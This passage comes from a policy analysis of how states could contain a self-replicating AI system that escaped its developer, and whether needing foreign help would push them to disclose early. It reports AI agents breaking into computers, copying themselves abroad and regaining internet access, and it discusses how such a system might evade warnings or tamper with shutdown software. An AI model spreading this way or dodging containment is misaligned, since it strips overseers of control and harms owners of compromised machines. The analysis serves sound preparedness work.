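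How quickly it could do so is less certain. Conficker's author released a modified variant four days after the defenders' announcement and a largely rewritten one about three weeks after it. The model in the Palisade demonstration exploited three different flaws in less than three hours, and OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within a day of the company restarting its tests on a rebuilt server. Neither AI case shows a system outmanoeuvring people who were trying to stop it, because the Palisade targets had no defenders and OpenAI had restarted the tests without understanding what its agents were doing. Some of the Palisade runs also failed because of ordinary technical problems, such as a file transfer timing out.

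Slow communication could give an AI system time to spread even if it didn't adapt cleverly. Nobody at Services Australia saw OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal for almost 36 hours. At the speed of the Palisade demonstration, a chain of copies could make about 40 further jumps in that time, if it always found a suitable target and never failed.

### Gruetzemacher's classes of containment

Several researchers have published plans for responding to an AI system that has escaped human control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts possible responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. It covers only catastrophic events, and distinguishes accidents from cases in which an AI system works against the people trying to contain it.

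| Class | Scale | If the system resists control | If the event is an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No more than about one data centre | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches and human checkpoints |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Shutting down networks or computing clusters, with a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators and cut-offs in national networks |
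| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting off power and production despite catastrophic damage | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

For accidents he recommends "circuit-breakers", automatic measures that are easy to reverse, like a halt in stock trading. Against a system that resists, officials would take increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they had verified that it was safe to lift. He suggests using a class of measures only when the incident is doing about as much damage as the measures would. Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so only an extremely damaging incident would justify them.

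The scheme leaves out the stage at which foreign help would matter most. Gruetzemacher thinks an event that spreads beyond one data centre is unlikely to stop at two or three, so he expects a jump from local measures to large ones. The Palisade demonstration suggests there is a stage in between. Its four copies were on four machines, and switching those off would have disrupted almost nobody, but no single government had authority over all of them. At this stage, a few phone calls might be enough if they reached the right people and those people believed the caller.

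Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework leaves out international coordination, which is one of its main limitations. He writes that no country could manage a major event involving distributed copies of an AI system unless other countries cooperated or it violated their sovereignty.

He also separates containment from "threat neutralization", which means removing what is left of the system before lifting the restrictions. Copies could lie dormant during the emergency and start again afterwards. This resembles the difference between a botnet takedown and remediation, and remediation has a poor record. In the PlugX campaign, only about one in 17 affected countries cleaned any computers. With an AI system, a country that had finished its clean-up could not safely reconnect to one that had not.

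### Whether a state could act alone

A frontier state would not need to ask for help if it could stop the system by itself. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examined three measures that the United States might be able to carry out quickly, alone and with worldwide effect. The study considered an extreme case, in which an AI system threatened human survival or the continuity of the US government.

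One option is to shut down the internet. The large "backbone" networks that carry traffic between other networks could stop announcing the routes to their addresses, which would make nearly all of the internet unreachable. But Vermeer thinks most of these networks are probably based outside the United States. The US government could more easily act against the domain name system, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are headquartered in the United States. The others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If the central servers went offline, most domain name lookups would probably fail within a day, but an AI system could still use numerical addresses, as Emotet did.

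Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. There are more than 1,000 exchanges where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Closing the largest 10 to 20 exchanges and some groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but some traffic would still get through by other routes. Copies of the AI system that were already running would keep running, and the people hunting for them would have to coordinate without the internet.

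The second option, an electromagnetic pulse, would involve detonating nuclear warheads high above the ground to damage electronics below. Vermeer estimates that one warhead would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. It would take 50 to 100 warheads to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The data centres might survive, since a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold. The pulse could also badly damage the power grid, which people would need in order to respond. Other nuclear powers could reasonably mistake the operation for a first strike.

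The last option is to use other AI systems against the spreading one. Vermeer considers "digital vermin", which would multiply quickly and compete for computing resources, and "hunter/killer" systems, which would find and destroy copies. Both remain speculative, and people could lose control of them too. Gruetzemacher adds that a hunter would probably need as much freedom to act as the system it was chasing. It would also enter computers in many countries without permission, raising the same legal objections as the Emotet clean-up on a far larger scale.

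Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable and that governments should coordinate before a crisis. His analysis also shows that even these extreme measures would be difficult for the United States to carry out alone. It would need foreign companies to shut down internet routing, and it would have to warn other nuclear powers before using a pulse.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants acted as the US government's senior national security committee during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such an exercise can improve decisions in Washington, but it cannot establish how real foreign governments would respond to a US request.

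### Smaller measures that need someone on the spot

Vermeer notes that more limited responses, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, would probably be better where authorities can identify particular targets. A cloud company can suspend an account or reduce a customer's access to chips on fairly weak evidence. With stronger evidence, it can disconnect a machine or cut its power on site, which is safer than sending a shutdown command if the AI system may have tampered with the software. Internet providers can discard traffic to and from a known copy of the system.

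These measures are much closer to a botnet takedown than Vermeer's three options are, and they do far less damage to everyone else. But they depend completely on cooperation from the people who control the machine. Whoever asks for help has to know where the copy is and persuade those people that the threat is real before the copy produces others. The measures would work best while there were only a few copies, but the evidence of a threat would likely be weakest then too.

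### Asking for help when nobody has committed a crime

The police who fought botnets were investigating crimes, and mutual legal assistance exists for criminal cases. Countries might be able to send a request about an AI system through the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which has contact points that operate 24 hours a day, or through the UN Convention against Cybercrime. Both treaties deal with crime, so it is uncertain whether they would cover a request about an accident.

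This might not matter in the first few days. Investigators usually discover a break-in before they know who is responsible. Hugging Face reported the July attack to the police without knowing whose agents had carried it out, and Paris prosecutors opened an investigation into PlugX after its operators had apparently abandoned it. A state that found an AI system breaking into computers could probably open a case against unknown persons and use it to make urgent requests.

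The request for help would weaken once the developer explained that nobody had intended the break-ins, because computer crimes generally require someone to have acted deliberately. Prosecutors could investigate the developer for negligence, but this kind of negligence may not be a crime in both countries. Australia is only now considering an offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI model. To ask for help, a frontier state would also have to treat one of its own leading companies as a suspect, which might discourage it from using a criminal channel at all.

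Criminal procedure also has a different purpose, which is to collect evidence and preserve it for a court. The state asking for help would mainly need someone to switch off a machine. The most important evidence would be the system's weights. If foreign police seized them and sent copies to prosecutors, they would create more copies of the system they were supposed to stop. The requesting state would need to specify in its request who may keep the weights and when they must delete them.

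A 24-hour contact point could help an official find the right person in another country at night. That person might not be able to act, depending on the treaty and national law, and the official might do better to approach the company that owns the machine. Hosting firms switched off most of the Avalanche servers after receiving abuse notices, and most of the registries that blocked Conficker's domains did so without a court order. A cloud company can usually close an account for breaking its terms of service, even if no one has committed a crime.

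## Whether needing foreign help would lead a state to disclose early

A frontier state that could not shut down every copy of a spreading AI system by itself might tell other countries while there was still time to act, because it would need their help.

1. Some copies run on computers abroad, and only companies or authorities there can switch them off.
2. Those companies and authorities will not act until somebody tells them enough to justify it.
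3. The copies multiply during any delay.
4. A state that wants to contain the system therefore gains by telling early.

Goodwill plays no part in this. A government that cared only about its own computers would still have a reason to call.

The argument supports selective disclosure, in which a state tells only those whose help it needs, and only what they need in order to act. It does not extend to a general warning to every government or the public, because its first two premises concern helpers. A state could accept the whole argument and still say nothing to most of the countries at risk.

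Several writers have published parts of this argument. Gruetzemacher's view that no country could manage a major event alone without violating others' sovereignty is close to the first premise. Goldstein describes a motive for the last step in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. He thinks the United States and China might be bound by an "obvious shared interest in averting an era of AI anarchy". But he uses that interest to argue for a new kind of arms control led by AI companies, and does not discuss whether either government would tell the other about an accident.

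VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit between the US and China may be close to the most their relationship allows. China is close enough to the US to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on AI. This is a reason to doubt that either country would disclose early, but McGuire is describing cooperation in general, and a government might behave differently in an emergency.

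### How well the premises hold

The frontier state would need foreign help to switch off most machines abroad, but not those in data centres that its own companies run there. Switching those off would only delay the AI system's spread, because the copies on other machines would keep multiplying.

A state that needs foreign help has to tell its partners enough for them to act, but that may be very little. In the Avalanche operation, hosting firms took 221 servers offline after receiving abuse notices, without needing to know about the plan beforehand. But a government would want to know more than a hosting firm before it ordered a data centre to close or let foreign police run commands on its citizens' computers. It would probably ask where the AI system came from and whether somebody had released it on purpose.

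The harm from delay depends on how fast the system can find new machines, which nobody has measured outside a test. If suitable targets are scarce, the number of copies might stay about the same, and a few days of silence would do little harm. Officials would have to decide whether to disclose without knowing how fast the system can spread.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Disclosing early is better for the state only if the damage it prevents outweighs the drawbacks and the state cannot expect to fix the problem quietly.

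### An invented example

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a state discovers 100 copies of a spreading AI system. The number of copies doubles every three days, and each copy does one unit of damage. Disclosure does the state 500 units of damage through lawsuits, lost secrets and embarrassment. If the state tells other countries now, they stop the system at once. Otherwise, it spends nine days trying to stop the system alone. If it fails, there are 800 copies and it has to ask for help anyway.

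Disclosing now leads to a loss of 100 + 500 = 600 units. Waiting and then failing to contain the system leads to a loss of 800 + 500 = 1,300. Let *p* be the chance that the state can contain the system alone, and assume no loss if it does. The expected loss from waiting is then (1 − *p*) × 1,300, which is more than 600 only when *p* is below about 0.54, so a state that thinks it has a 60% chance of success will keep quiet.

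More generally, suppose there are *N* copies now and *gN* after the wait, and disclosure harms the state by *D*. The state discloses immediately if *p* is below (*g* − 1)*N* / (*gN* + *D*), which is the extra harm from waiting divided by the total harm if the state waits and fails. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cost of telling now | Cost of waiting and failing | State tells at once if *p* is below |
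|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 600 | 1,300 | 0.54 |
| Disclosure costs 200 instead of 500 | 300 | 1,000 | 0.70 |
| Half the damage is abroad, and the state ignores it | 550 | 900 | 0.39 |
| Help takes three days to arrive | 700 | 2,100 | 0.67 |
| Help works only half the time, and total failure costs 5,000 | 3,050 | 3,400 | 0.10 |
| The state decides again on day nine, with 800 copies | 1,300 | 6,900 | 0.81 |

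Arranging help in advance could make disclosure less damaging, because the state would be telling a few known officials who had already agreed to keep the matter confidential. In the example, reducing the damage from 500 to 200 raises the threshold from 0.54 to 0.70. The reliability of the help matters even more. If foreign partners fail to stop the system half the time, the state gains so little from an early request that it discloses at once only when it has almost no chance of succeeding alone.

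Faster help reduces the damage in every case, but it also makes a late request less harmful, so the state has more reason to try to contain the system alone first. An arrangement that only made help faster would lower the threshold for doing so from 0.67 to 0.54. An agreement to help quickly should therefore also reduce the drawbacks of disclosure for the state, or require it to disclose.

Overconfidence makes early disclosure less likely. Suppose officials believe *p* is 0.6 when it is really 0.3. They wait, expecting an average loss of 520 units, but the true average is 910, which is 310 more than if they had told at once. If the loss from disclosure had been only 200, the same officials would have told at once despite their mistake, because 0.6 is below the threshold of 0.70. This mistake is easy to make when the government relies on the developer's own account. OpenAI, for example, overlooked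 one version of a model when it first reported a complete shutdown in July.

The example assumes that a state which succeeds alone suffers no damage in the meantime, which favors waiting. Counting 100 units of damage in that case would raise the threshold to 0.58. The example also assumes that the government knows *p* and the doubling time, which favors disclosure. A real government would not know either, and several departments might disagree about both.

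The last row suggests that a state which kept quiet at first would probably disclose eventually, because the reasons to disclose grow stronger as the copies multiply. This is consistent with the EternalBlue case, in which the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft only after the exploit was stolen. A state's need for help is therefore better evidence that it will disclose eventually than that it will disclose early.

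### Getting help without explaining why

A state could also try to get the benefits of foreign help without the drawbacks of disclosure. The simplest way is for the state or the developer to write directly to the companies that own the machines, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face and JFrog in July. But companies can ignore such requests, as the Ukrainian host did in the Mirai case, or take a long time to read them. OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unread for 36 hours. At the example's rate of growth, the number of copies would grow by about 41% in that time.

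The sender could call the system ordinary malware. A notice that someone has hacked a server and is using it to attack others would be accurate, and hosting firms handle many like it. But the firm would then treat the case as routine. It might restart the machine from an infected backup, or give the notice the low priority that most governments gave to PlugX. The firm might also soon discover what the system is. Hugging Face's staff recognised their attacker as an autonomous AI system within days. A government that discovered it had been misled would have less reason to believe the next request, so this approach would probably work only for the first few machines.

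Telling only allies is more promising. The Emotet takedown shows that eight or nine governments can prepare an operation together in secret, and allies could pass on a request without naming its source. However, an AI system would presumably choose any machines it could break into, regardless of country, so some might be outside allied countries. The Palisade demonstration used only four machines, and one was in India.

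The remaining option is to act on foreign machines without asking, as the police did with Emotet. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a 2026 presidential memorandum that creates a similar American programme. Private companies, under federal control, will be able to spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups that use computers to commit crimes against the United States or its citizens. The programme covers any such group unless it is part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one. If American intelligence agencies cannot show a link to a foreign government, officials are to assume that there is none.

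An AI system that had escaped from an American developer would not be a foreign criminal group, so the programme as written would not cover it. But in the first days, nobody might know where the system had come from. The government could mistake its activity for the work of foreign criminals and authorise a company to attack the machines the system was using. A later president could also extend the programme to accidents. Just Security notes that nothing in the memorandum rules out using AI agents for these operations, and warns that people could lose control of those agents too.

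If the United States remotely removed the AI system from foreign machines without telling their governments, it would not have to ask for help, but it might not keep the incident secret. A machine's owner could detect the intrusion and report it, and the owner's government would then discover an unexplained American attack on its territory. If that government were a rival, this could be much more dangerous than a request for help. The operation would also require a way into each machine and a way to remove the system once inside.

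All these methods require the state to know where the copies are. If it does not, it cannot choose whom to ask, and it may need to publicly warn every owner of suitable machines what to look for and which flaws to fix. This is a separate reason for openness, and it applies even if no foreign government has to act. However, an AI system with internet access might read a public warning and change its methods, as Conficker's author did after the defenders went public. A state with a partial list of locations might therefore contact the owners on it first and warn everyone else only once those machines were off.

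### Helpers could obtain the weights

None of the registries that blocked Conficker's domains had any use for the worm. But a copy of an AI system that runs on its own includes the weights, so whoever takes the machine it runs on gets the model. A state that asks for help could therefore be telling a foreign government where to find one of its most valuable secrets.

Rivals already appear to work hard to get things much less valuable than a model's weights. Goldstein reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese start-ups of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million conversations with its Claude model. Those conversations could at best help a company imitate the model, whereas anyone with the weights and enough chips could run the original.

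Staying silent might not protect the model's weights, because they would already be on machines abroad. The owner of a hacked machine could copy them whether or not anyone disclosed the event, and might find them without help, as Hugging Face found its intruders. If the weights were already public, as with the Qwen models that copied themselves in the Palisade tests, there would be no secret to protect. The state could also ask a company to disconnect a machine without saying what was on it, although the company could still examine the disk afterwards.

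These replies are strongest once the system has spread widely. If there are 800 copies in dozens of countries, someone has probably found one already. But if there is only one copy abroad, on a machine whose owner has noticed nothing, disclosure may give away a secret that silence would have protected. The fear of losing the weights is therefore likely to discourage disclosure most at the beginning, when outside help would be most effective.

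In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend that governments strengthen the security of model weights. Better security would make an escape less likely, but it would not help with weights already on a foreign disk. An ally might honour an agreement to delete them, but a rival would have a strong incentive to cheat, and the state that asked for help could hardly check whether the weights had been deleted.

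### The machines could be in a rival state

The police who shut down botnets sometimes lacked help from the country where the criminals lived, but they could usually get the servers or domain names they needed somewhere else. Copies of an AI system with no controller have to be shut down where they are running, so if ten of them are in a Chinese data centre, someone in China has to switch them off.

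China might refuse to help, or bargain for something in return. It might also conclude that the United States was too busy to respond to a crisis elsewhere. But China would have its own computers to protect, and the .cn registry set a precedent for cooperating in an emergency when it quickly agreed to block Conficker's domain names in 2009.

That request was much easier to grant, though, because ICANN and a group of companies made it, nobody blamed the United States for the worm, and blocking the domain names gave China no secret it could exploit. The case suggests that China would disconnect machines that endangered its own networks, but it gives little evidence about whether China would then delete the AI's weights.

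Telling a rival early might prevent retaliation, even if the rival gives no help. A spreading AI system that broke into Chinese computers would look like an American cyberattack, especially if investigators recognised the model as American. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have not agreed which incidents to report or how to react to a report, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

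Avoiding retaliation may be a better reason for early disclosure to a rival than the need for help. It applies as soon as the system enters the rival's computers, even if the frontier state expects to regain control. The state also needs to tell only the government that might retaliate. But that government has to believe the disclosure, and a state that had attacked deliberately would also have reason to call it an accident.

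### What participants did in the RAND exercise

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, American officials and analysts worked through a similar problem. Smith and colleagues held four sessions over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Participants, playing senior US officials, first learned of a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and of similar attacks worldwide, with no indication of who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack, were spreading through computer systems around the world and had taken control of factories.

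The participants' attitude to China depended almost entirely on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks. They considered these responses incompatible, because the government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close help.

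Once they knew the cause, participants in all four sessions said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before any crisis and a plan for bringing in other countries quickly. They also wanted ways to discourage hostile states from exploiting the emergency, so they hoped for China's help without trusting it. They noted that the United States might need foreign companies to shut down imported robots.

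Participants in two sessions also discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed for the response. They agreed that the government would need a clear message but disagreed about what it should ask people to do. Selective disclosure mostly avoids this problem with general warnings.

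The exercise supports the first premise of the disclosure argument, because people in the role of decision-makers concluded that they needed foreign help. It does not test whether that need would lead a state to disclose early. The scenario left the agents' origin open, so nobody had to decide whether to admit that an American company had built them. The attacks were also worldwide and public from the start, which left no opportunity for early disclosure. The participants were acting as victims looking for allies, a much more comfortable position than that of a frontier state whose own developer had caused the accident.

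Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials. The rest were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and only one of the four sessions was made up entirely of officials. But participants in all four asked for a channel to Beijing, so the request did not depend on one unusual group.

### Who would tell the government

A government cannot disclose an accident that the developer has not reported. Earlier in 2026, Goldstein wrote that the United States had no federal standards for reporting and disclosure on AI safety and security. At OpenAI, almost eight weeks passed between the first warning signs and the shutdown of the tests. In the invented example, a delay that long would matter far more than any decision the government made afterwards.

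Somani and colleagues found that governments and developers had no common framework for responding to a loss of control over an AI system, and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting of AI risks and possible incidents, and set up channels through which developers' employees can report concerns safely. They also recommend that developers define who inside the company must be told about an incident, and practise the procedure.

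A clear reporting threshold and channels for employees to report through seem especially useful. A reporting law would not have helped much in June if the employees who saw the warnings did not think they were reportable. A clear threshold, such as any agent reaching the internet without permission, would have left less to their judgement. Employee channels would give them another way to report if managers decided to wait.

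Mandatory reporting of this kind is selective disclosure to the developer's own government, which can then decide whether to tell other countries. It could even keep information from foreign victims, because officials might classify a report that the company would otherwise have sent them directly. A reporting rule should therefore leave developers free to warn the owners of affected machines while the government considers what to do. Somani and colleagues also call for closer international coordination among developers, government departments and national AI safety institutes.

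### The US–China incident channel

The US and China may now be setting up the back channel that RAND's participants wanted. On 25 September 2026, at the end of a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House calls it the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China calls it the China–US AI Dialogue.

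The announcement gave no date for the channel to begin operating. It also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). The summit had ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, leads the American side of the dialogue. On 10 November he said the US and China would set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a serious incident or what either side had to do after an alert.

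Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included that agreement. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November.

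Meanwhile, the two countries were competing just as hard. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. The day after the meeting, Bessent argued that American companies had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A Chinese official who received an American alert would have to judge it with remarks like these in mind.

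A working channel would mainly make disclosure easier, by giving an American official a counterpart who expects such calls and by keeping the message between governments. This is selective disclosure, and nothing announced so far obliges either country to warn third countries or the public. The experts VOA interviewed disagree about when to call, which may matter more in practice than the channel's technology.

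Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger for an alert would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would apply at a spreading AI system's first break-in, while Chan's might not apply until there were hundreds of copies. But a threshold as low as Triolo's could produce so many alerts that officials stop reading them closely. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. A better rule might be to require an alert whenever a model's weights start running on a foreign computer without authorization.

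Triolo also says that both countries would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home, and that how long the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. An alert with a machine's address and a request to cut its power would reveal much less than one that described the model, but China might reasonably ask for more before it acted. The two governments could agree in advance on what a first alert must contain and what the recipient may do with any model weights it finds. They would also need a communication line that an AI system could not tamper with, since participants in one of the RAND sessions raised the concern that ordinary telecommunications could be compromised in this way.
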